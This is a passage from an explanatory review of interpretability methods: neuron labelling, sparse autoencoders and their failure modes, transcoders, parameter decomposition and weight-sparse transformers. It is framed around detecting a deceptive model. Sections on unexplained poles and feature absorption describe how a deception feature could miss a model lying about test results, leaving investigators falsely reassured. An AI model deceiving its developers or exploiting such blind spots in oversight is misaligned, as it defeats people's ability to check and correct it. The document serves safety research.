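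Nanda also objects that explanations of single neurons may be incomplete, because a neuron's effects may depend on which other neurons are active. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center likewise argued that researchers need to explain the circuit, and that labels for single neurons do not do this. Cammarata partly agrees. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he says he now thinks of neurons as "control flow", and that it is better to ask what a neuron lets through than whether it has one meaning. Tigges and colleagues define their modes by circuits for much the same reason. They still describe each neuron separately, though, and these descriptions do not necessarily explain what a few thousand neurons compute together.

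The size of Qwen3-32B shows roughly how much is missing. According to its published configuration, the model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, for a total of 1,638,400 neurons and 3,276,800 poles, two for each neuron.

| Cammarata's category | Estimated share | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| One main job | about 90% | about 2,950,000 |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | about 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% | about 66,000–131,000 |

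If the preliminary audits are representative of the whole model, each layer contains between 1,024 and 2,048 poles that nobody can explain, which is a large gap for enumerative safety. If a deceptive model has one telltale pole, and researchers are as likely to understand it as any other, a search that finds nothing would reduce a 10% probability of deception to between 0.2% and 0.4%. That would be an excellent result, but it is doubtful that researchers would be as likely to understand the telltale pole. Poles may be hard to understand because they represent something rare or unfamiliar, and a plan to deceive the developers could well be both.

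Cammarata expects the gap to shrink. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer narrows down the others, and thinks it may be easier to understand the whole network than to pull out the parts that matter most. He doubts that "deception" will turn out to be one thing inside a model, and thinks it is probably made of smaller parts that researchers will have to find by looking. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that idea highly speculative.

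If deception consists of many parts, a small share of unexplained poles matters more. A circuit of 100 poles, about as many as the neurons that controlled subject–verb agreement, would contain two to four unexplained ones on average. If these are spread evenly through the model, the chance that researchers understand all 100 is 13% at best and 2% at worst. They could still learn a lot about the circuit from the others, but they couldn't rule out that the unexplained poles change its behavior in situations they haven't examined.

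## Decomposing trained models after the fact

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the usual tool for decomposing a trained model, have extracted millions of features, including some that control the model's behaviour as their labels suggest. But two SAEs can give quite different lists of features for the same model, and nobody has shown that any such list is complete.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

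An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on activations recorded from the model. Its encoder converts a list of activations $x$ into a strength $f_i$ for each of $F$ features. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one direction per feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write this as

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\, d_i$$

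where $e_i$ is the encoder's list of weights for feature $i$, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $b_i$ and $b$ are constants. $F$ is usually much larger than the number of entries in $x$. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Minimizing it alone would be nearly useless for interpretation, because an SAE with 4,096 features could copy each of 512 ReLU neurons into its own feature, leave the other features unused, and make no error. The second term, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features. Each strength is multiplied by the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

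The pentagon from the toy networks shows how the penalty separates overlapping features. Suppose an SAE has learned all five directions, each of length 1, and receives an activation produced by feature 2 at strength 1. It can reproduce this activation exactly with feature 2 alone, or with the neighbouring features 1 and 3 at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is 1 for the first reading and 3.24 for the second, so it favours the correct one. But it favours the wrong one when features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, because feature 2 alone reproduces their sum with a penalty of 0.62 instead of 2. The method therefore relies on such combinations being rare.

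The L1 penalty also distorts the strengths of features the SAE identifies correctly. If one feature is present with strength $s$, the SAE minimises $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = s - \lambda/2$. It understates every strength by $\lambda/2$ and misses any feature weaker than that. Newer variants instead limit how many features are active. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over many tokens, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves strengths above it unchanged. These designs remove the penalty on strength that caused the underestimates, but they still reward the SAE for using few features, which causes other problems.

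### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Two groups developed the method for language models at about the same time in 2023. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. The Anthropic group used a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of various sizes on 8 billion of its activations and mainly studied one with 4,096 features. They deliberately kept the encoder simple, because a more powerful search might have found features that the model itself could not read.

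One of the features responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron matched the feature. The neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of languages other than English, and at least 27 neurons contributed appreciably to the feature's direction. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

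To compare features with neurons, one of the researchers rated 162 of them without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Differences in what the raters were doing may explain why this seems to conflict with Cammarata's finding that most neurons are clean. Bricken's team sampled the whole range of activations, including weak ones, and the model was tiny by modern standards.

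When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had deleted the layer, which they describe as recovering 79% of the layer's contribution. An SAE with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. These figures measure how well the features reproduce the layer, which is easier than reproducing it from people's descriptions of the features. The researchers considered testing the descriptions directly, but estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

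The main doubt was whether this would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues answered it by training three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But many features in the larger SAEs were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

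| Features in the SAE | Share dead | Features active at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in this model probably refers to the largest SAE. If so, it is the number of entries in the SAE's dictionary, fewer than 12 million of which were active in the sample.

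The features that did work were often impressive. One in *Scaling Monosemanticity* responds to errors in computer code, including misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid input. It works across programming languages but doesn't respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Forcing it to three times its maximum strength made the model produce an error message for correct code. Forcing it strongly negative made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. These results suggest that the feature affects how the model handles errors, rather than merely correlating with them.

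The researchers found it much harder to measure whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present. They checked that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages, but left a systematic test to future work. They also found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest SAE, although Claude could name every borough.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. They reduced the share of dead features to 7%, partly by adding a loss term that trains inactive features. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. By that measure, the SAE left out much of what made GPT-4 better than a model trained with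 far less compute.

Training SAEs for a whole family of models is too expensive for most researchers outside the big companies, so Google has released ready-made ones. Its Gemma Scope 2 suite covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026). Chopra tested whether SAEs from the suite still gave similar readings after he trained the 1-billion-parameter model further on tasks such as logical reasoning. In a late layer, the average cosine similarity between the activations before and after the extra training was 0.960 (1 would mean identical directions), but the similarity between the SAE readings was only 0.557.

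Even with a cosine of 0.96, the new activation can have a component perpendicular to the old one that is 28% as long as the original, and a modest change can push a feature across its threshold, switching it on or off. The experiment doesn't show whether the features' meanings changed, but a developer who fine-tunes a model can't assume that the old labels still work, and would need to check them or train a new SAE.

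### Splitting

An SAE with more features tends to find more specific ones, a pattern Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. They found one feature for base64 (the encoding that turned up in Cammarata's "pr" neuron) with a dictionary of 512 features, three with 4,096, and many more with 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose.

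Bricken's team conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, many of them very similar, and that a smaller dictionary summarises it. If that is right, choosing the wrong dictionary size loses detail but doesn't mislead anyone. But other researchers have since trained SAEs on the feature directions of an existing SAE and broken its features into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". It is therefore unclear whether breaking features down this way ends in a set of basic units.

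Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) propose a partial fix in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They train nested dictionaries, in which the first few features must reconstruct the activations as well as they can, and so must each larger group that includes them. The resulting SAE contains both general and specific features, but the number of features it lists for a model still depends on a setting the researcher chose.

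### Absorption

Splitting is a more serious problem when the general feature survives but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* using the task of identifying a word's first letter, where the right answer is never in doubt.

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction $w$, both of length 1. On the word "short", the activation is $s + w$. On other words that start with S, the activation includes $s$ but not $w$, and we can ignore the rest. A person would want two features, one for $s$ and one for $w$, both active on "short". The L1 penalty on "short" is then $2\lambda$.

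The SAE can do better by choosing

$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((s-w)\cdot x\big),\quad d_1 = s, \qquad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x),\quad d_2 = s + w$$

On other S words, feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 is inactive, so the reconstruction is $s$. On "short", $(s-w)\cdot(s+w) = 0$, so feature 1 is inactive and feature 2 reproduces $s + w$. There is still no reconstruction error, but the penalty for "short" has fallen to $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. Training a TopK SAE also favors this solution, because it uses one active feature instead of two. The "short" feature has absorbed the "starts with S" feature on this word, so it now represents both the word and its first letter.

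Chanin and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment with four true features. The SAE recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them could occur only together with another.

They then found it in Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When they removed this component from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The model therefore still had the first-letter information, but in a feature whose label would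 have given nobody a reason to check it.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had trained. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. Their count is probably too low, because they included a case only if the main feature was completely inactive and a single other feature had clearly taken over.

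The same thing could happen to a feature for deception. It might fire on nearly every lie in the researchers' examples but not when the model lies about test results, because a more specific feature has absorbed those cases. An investigator would take the lack of firing as evidence of honesty. Collecting more examples of the feature firing would not reveal the problem, because those examples exclude the lies it misses.

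Chanin's team could only suggest possible fixes. The Matryoshka design was a later attempt at one, and Bussmann and colleagues report that it reduces absorption with slightly worse reconstruction. It works because the general feature has to help reconstruct "short" before the specific feature is available. Their results are good evidence of an improvement, but they don't show that the holes are gone. Holes are also much easier to look for with first letters than with deception, because nobody has a full list of cases of deception.

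### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE finds the features that the model uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs as closely as possible, once by encoder weights and once by direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller SAE on a smaller model, Pythia 160M.

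The threshold is fairly generous, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45° between two directions. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Each SAE missed some easily interpreted features that another had found, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

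How many features SAEs share across seeds depends on the choice of SAE. Earlier work on GPT-2, including Braun, Taylor and colleagues' *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that over 90% of features were shared, but it used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more. They also found that agreement rises with longer training and falls as the dictionary grows, which counts against the plan of finding every feature by making dictionaries larger.

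Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features turned up in nearly every SAE, a smaller group turned up in almost none, and few were in between. The average was about 75%. (Their test was less strict than the one for Llama because it compared only the features' directions.)

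Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, enough to roughly offset their lower activity. The unstable features also tended to be less interesting. Automatic explanations mentioned a substring, or fragment of a word, for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

The directions of the unstable features changed from seed to seed, but together they covered largely the same space. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional region using three perpendicular directions, while another uses a direction midway between them. That direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the three, so it counts as a new feature even though it lies entirely within the region the first SAE found.

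Researchers have proposed several repairs, such as tying the features to examples in the data or combining several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on a standard set of tests. So the repair does what it was meant to, at least in GPT-2, but features that SAEs agree on can still be wrong. If training rewards absorption whatever the seed, the SAEs may all learn a "starts with S" feature that misses the same words.

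### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction at all. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If we number the days from 0 to 6, day $t$ lies at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/7),\ \sin(2\pi t/7)\big)$$

Arranging the days of the week in a circle is convenient for questions such as what day comes two days after Saturday, because adding two days is a rotation by about 103° and the circle continues from Sunday to Monday. An SAE can cover the circle with a separate feature for each day. Each feature would be easy to label correctly, but the list of labels wouldn't show that the model treats the days as positions on a circle.

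Engels and his colleagues found the circle by grouping SAE features with similar directions and looking at each group as a whole. This method can work for a structure as regular as the days of the week. For most concepts, though, researchers don't know in advance what shape to look for, and a group of similar features could also result from ordinary feature splitting.

### Good scores on meaningless networks

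Researchers usually have a language model explain SAE features and then score the explanations, much as OpenAI did for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score means the SAE has found something the model learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, which erased everything the models had learned, and then trained SAEs on these randomized models.

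In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the features of the random network scored about as well as those of the trained one. Scores were close to chance only in a control experiment that kept the trained network but gave each token a new random representation every time it occurred. Consistent token representations therefore explain much of the random network's score. A random network still processes the word "nature" consistently, so an SAE can find a feature for it that another language model can easily explain.

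The scores did separate the two kinds of network better in small models, which fits an earlier check by Bricken and colleagues. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and found many features for single words, plus others that made no sense to them. Heap and colleagues also found a difference in large models when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. Features in later layers became less tied to particular tokens in trained networks but not in random ones.

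This result doesn't show that SAE features are an illusion. A random network has no sensible behaviour to steer, so experiments like the one on code errors are not open to the same objection. But an average score from automatic explanations is weak evidence about learned computation unless researchers also report the score for a random network. Heap's team recommends doing this routinely, which would improve the test but not the SAE itself.

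### Polysemantic features inside SAEs

The same scores can also hide differences between features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs, paying particular attention to dominant features, which account for the largest share of total activation and matter more for tracing how a model reached an answer. Of the thousands of features in the median SAE, the ten that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on a typical input.

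For each feature, a language model wrote an explanation. A judge then used it to rank three passages that activated the feature weakly, moderately and strongly. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, so dominant features were slightly harder to explain. This gap persisted when the judge and the length of the explanations changed. A wrong ranking doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings, because the explanation may be poor. But in a separate experiment with artificial data, where the true concepts were known, dominant features were more likely to mix them.

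The Matryoshka design didn't prevent this. Its dominant features scored 4 percentage points lower than the others. Two other designs, Gated and JumpReLU, showed no significant gap, but Zhang and Wang suspect this is because the versions they tested allowed more features to be active at once. That would fit Mencattini and colleagues' finding that an SAE that doesn't mix concepts may need more active features.

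Zhang and Wang also found many features that pointed in nearly the same direction but fired in different contexts, which they call sharding. In one SAE, a feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fired together, and anyone reading the examples would label them differently. But adding either feature's direction to the model's activations made "aim" more likely in most of the prompts tested, and the two had very similar effects on the output. An investigator who removed one feature might wrongly conclude that the model no longer had that tendency. Zhang and Wang recommend checking the dominant features for both problems before relying on an SAE. They do not yet have a training method that fixes either problem.

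### From features to computation

Even a perfect list of the features in a layer would not explain how the model calculates them. Features in successive layers are hard to connect because an MLP lies between them, and the effect of one feature on another depends on which of the MLP's neurons are active.

A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP itself. It looks like an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's *output* through a small number of active features. Researchers can then put it in the MLP's place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. If feature $i$ in one layer has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder weights $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ on the same token is, apart from a rescaling between layers,

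$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the input, so it is a real connection strength between two features, one that people can hope to understand.

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which uses transcoders whose features can each contribute to the outputs of all later layers. The researchers run the original model on one prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones). They hold these patterns fixed, replace the MLPs with transcoders, and calculate how much every active feature contributes to every other feature and to the answer. They then delete the unimportant connections to get an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model may have got from the prompt to its next word.

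The transcoders don't match the MLPs exactly, so the graph includes "error nodes" that supply the difference. Without such corrections, the researchers' largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had the same most likely next word as the original only about half the time.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and had it write the second. Features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model usually wrote a line ending in a different rhyme, such as "habit". This is strong evidence that the model was planning ahead, and such evidence would have been hard to get from a list of features alone.

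The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged which results were satisfying, and they warn that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model, so the figure doesn't estimate how much of the model they understood. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Anthropic has since proposed a way to trace this, but it doesn't address the error nodes.

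A transcoder only has to match the MLP's output, so it may compute that output differently. It might represent as a memorised list something that the model calculates, and the two would agree until someone tried a case outside the list. Changing features in the original model, as in the rhyming experiment, is a good check on this, but each check covers one mechanism on some prompts. Arora and colleagues' circuits of ordinary neurons avoid the problem because those neurons are part of the model itself.

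### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition tries to divide up the model's weights, which are what training actually produced, instead of the activations they produce on particular texts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They look for components $P_c$ that add up to the original weights $\theta$,

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

and they train the components so that each is as simple as possible and only a few are needed on any given input. "Needed" has a concrete meaning here. If the researchers remove all the other components, the model's output should stay almost the same.

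The pentagon network again illustrates the method, whose tests included a similar network. Its weight matrix $W$ has one column for each of the five features, so an obvious decomposition has five components, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. With the lengths and biases used earlier, if only feature 1 is active, the network gives the same output with the other four columns removed. If features 1 and 3 are both active, its output wrongly includes feature 2. To reproduce that mistake, we need the component for feature 2 as well as those for features 1 and 3. This counts in the method's favour, because an explanation of a model should account for its errors.

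Since the components have to add up to the original weights, they should leave nothing equivalent to the 35% of variance that an SAE may fail to explain. A component can also include weights from several layers, so researchers don't have to assume that a feature is a single direction in one layer. These properties are meant to fix two of the worst problems with SAEs. In small networks where the researchers already knew the right answer, the method found roughly the components they expected.

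The original procedure required a lot of computation and was very sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical. It uses simpler components and removes random amounts of the ones that are supposed to be unnecessary, which makes it harder for a component to look unnecessary by luck. Its tests, too, were on small networks with known mechanisms, so they don't show that the method would work on a language model with billions of weights. Even if the components add up to the whole model, they may be impossible for a person to interpret.

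## Training models whose parts have single meanings

Developers would have much less to decompose if training produced parts with single meanings. Researchers have tried to train such models by changing the activation function, setting most weights to zero, or forcing predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. The clearest results so far come from tiny models. In larger models, either the gain in clarity was small or the design makes only the last step of the computation understandable.

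### An activation function that discourages mixing

In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron's activation depends only on its own input, so the layer doesn't penalise a feature for being spread over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons compete. They started from GeLU, a common activation function that is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid depends on one neuron's input, and they replaced it with a softmax, which depends on the inputs to all the neurons in the layer:

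$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In a layer of eight neurons, a feature that sends 4 to one neuron and nothing to the others produces an activation of about 3.5 in that neuron. A feature that sends 2 to each of four neurons has an input vector of the same length, but each activation is only 0.44. Its output vector is about a quarter as long as the concentrated feature's, and this difference creates a training pressure to align features with single neurons.

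On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but a SoLU model predicted text only about as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. The gap was larger for bigger models. The researchers then added LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed mean and spread. This made SoLU models perform about as well as ordinary ones at every size up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, with differences equivalent to changing the model's size by 5% or less.

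Some of the researchers judged the interpretability of 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on passages that strongly activated each neuron, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. They judged only 60 neurons from each version of that model, so the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

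The SoLU models let the researchers understand neurons in early layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. For example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. But they also reported a serious flaw in their method.

LayerNorm can undo the suppression that SoLU was meant to provide. In the eight-neuron example, it makes the concentrated and spread-out features equal in length again. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore still influence the model, as long as no concentrated feature is active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this is partly why performance recovered.

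One of the researchers checked a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand passages according to whether they fitted that description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and covered only one neuron, and he did not sort the passages blind. If the pattern is general, a researcher who looks only at activations before LayerNorm could label every neuron correctly and still miss many of the layer's features.

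The team took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. That is reasonable, but LayerNorm may also have made the models easier to train, which was the original reason for adding it.

They have since become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because it only shows whether a neuron has a single meaning when it fires strongly. Designing a model to do well on this measure may just move the other meanings into weaker firings. Cammarata's figures for ordinary models also concern strong firings, but nobody trained those models' neurons to have a single meaning when they fire strongly, so there is less reason to suspect that their weak firings hide other meanings.

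### Steering training towards a cleaner solution

The toy models discussed earlier suggested that when a layer has too few neurons, giving each one a single meaning worsens performance. Even with enough neurons, a network may still end up polysemantic. Jermyn and colleagues' *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) showed that the same small network can have both monosemantic and polysemantic minima, which are settings of the weights that small adjustments can't improve. The path training takes determines which one it reaches.

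The researchers noticed that they could tell how monosemantic a network was from its neurons' biases, and used this to push training towards more monosemantic minima. Wider layers also made the networks more monosemantic, but the additional neurons require more computation.

Rarer features had the same effect, whereas in *Toy Models of Superposition* they led to more mixing. So even in toy networks, how the frequency of features affects polysemanticity depends on the set-up, and nobody knows which set-up is the better guide to a language model.

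### Setting most of the weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, restricted the connections between neurons instead of the neurons' activations. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron takes input from every channel of the residual stream, the list of numbers that represents the token. Most of the OpenAI models had 2,048 channels, but in the sparsest ones only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with a handful of connections can't easily help represent a concept spread over hundreds of channels.

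Sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in an ordinary model. Almost any rotation of the stream would turn zero weights into nonzero ones, so the individual channels become meaningful units.

Training began with all the weights in use. After each update, the procedure kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, gradually keeping fewer over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The researchers also limited the activations so that about a quarter could be nonzero at once, and they trained the models on Python code.

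They then tested whether particular behaviours had small circuits. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream.

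To find this set, they gave each node a switch and trained the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + k \times (\text{number of nodes switched on})$$

where $k$ sets the price of each node. If a node is off, its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. When the researchers switched off a circuit and left the rest of the model running, the model did the task much worse, so it needed the circuit's nodes.

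### A circuit small enough to draw

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string.

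An attention head finds a token by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each token in the context. It then averages the tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. Suppose the match is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 20} \approx 0.88$$

If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88. The sign determines which closing mark the model makes more likely. (These numbers are only an illustration, but the mechanism is the one the researchers found.)

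The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues examined the nodes' activations across all the training data and found that some had exactly one meaning but others did not. Weight sparsity therefore reduces polysemanticity but does not eliminate it. For harder tasks, they found that concepts were often still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

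A second circuit provides better evidence that the researchers understood the model, because they used it to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. This circuit closes a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. The model has an "open bracket" signal, which it averages over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. This is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket.

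In tests, the model closed long nested lists wrongly. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list could also cause errors. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

This second circuit was much less tidy. Its six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task. They had chosen this circuit and the two others they studied by hand because all three looked simple. In a comment on Leo Gao's 2025 post announcing the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as one for the goals and principles a model uses to make important decisions. The published circuits provide little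 evidence about this.

### When the small circuit is the wrong one

A small circuit that gets the right answers may not do what the full model does. Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated the experiments with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits here too, although the advantage was weak on one of the three tasks.

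Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. That difference is mildly reassuring, but if pruning can find a circuit for a rule the model doesn't follow, it can also find a false circuit for a rule the model does follow.

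Another test shows how this can mislead people about a model's behavior on new inputs. The model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ..." with "him" or "her", matching the first name. The sentences used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. But many pruning runs found a circuit that got nearly all of these same-gender sentences wrong.

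Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while the OpenAI team fixed them at their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results cast doubt on the pruning procedure but don't show whether sparse training itself makes models clearer. In the discussion, a researcher suggested switching off random or deliberately chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, since a faithful circuit should pass all these tests.

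More recent work explains the weights one at a time instead of searching for a small circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. Weights of zero need no explanation, so this would cover a large part of the network. The result supports the case for sparse training, though a person could understand many single weights without knowing what they do together.

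### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At that rate, if an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse model would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

Part of the reason is the hardware. AI chips have special units that multiply large, full blocks of numbers, and these units can't skip zeros scattered irregularly through a block. Gao and colleagues note that on Nvidia's H100 chip they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's more flexible units. A program that uses the flexible units to skip the zeros therefore starts with a 16-fold disadvantage in speed. The researchers expect better software and training methods to reduce the inefficiency, but they don't think these models can ever be as efficient as ordinary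 ones.

Making the model sparser at a fixed size improved interpretability but reduced capability. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Doing so was still a challenge a year later, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

### Bridges to an ordinary model

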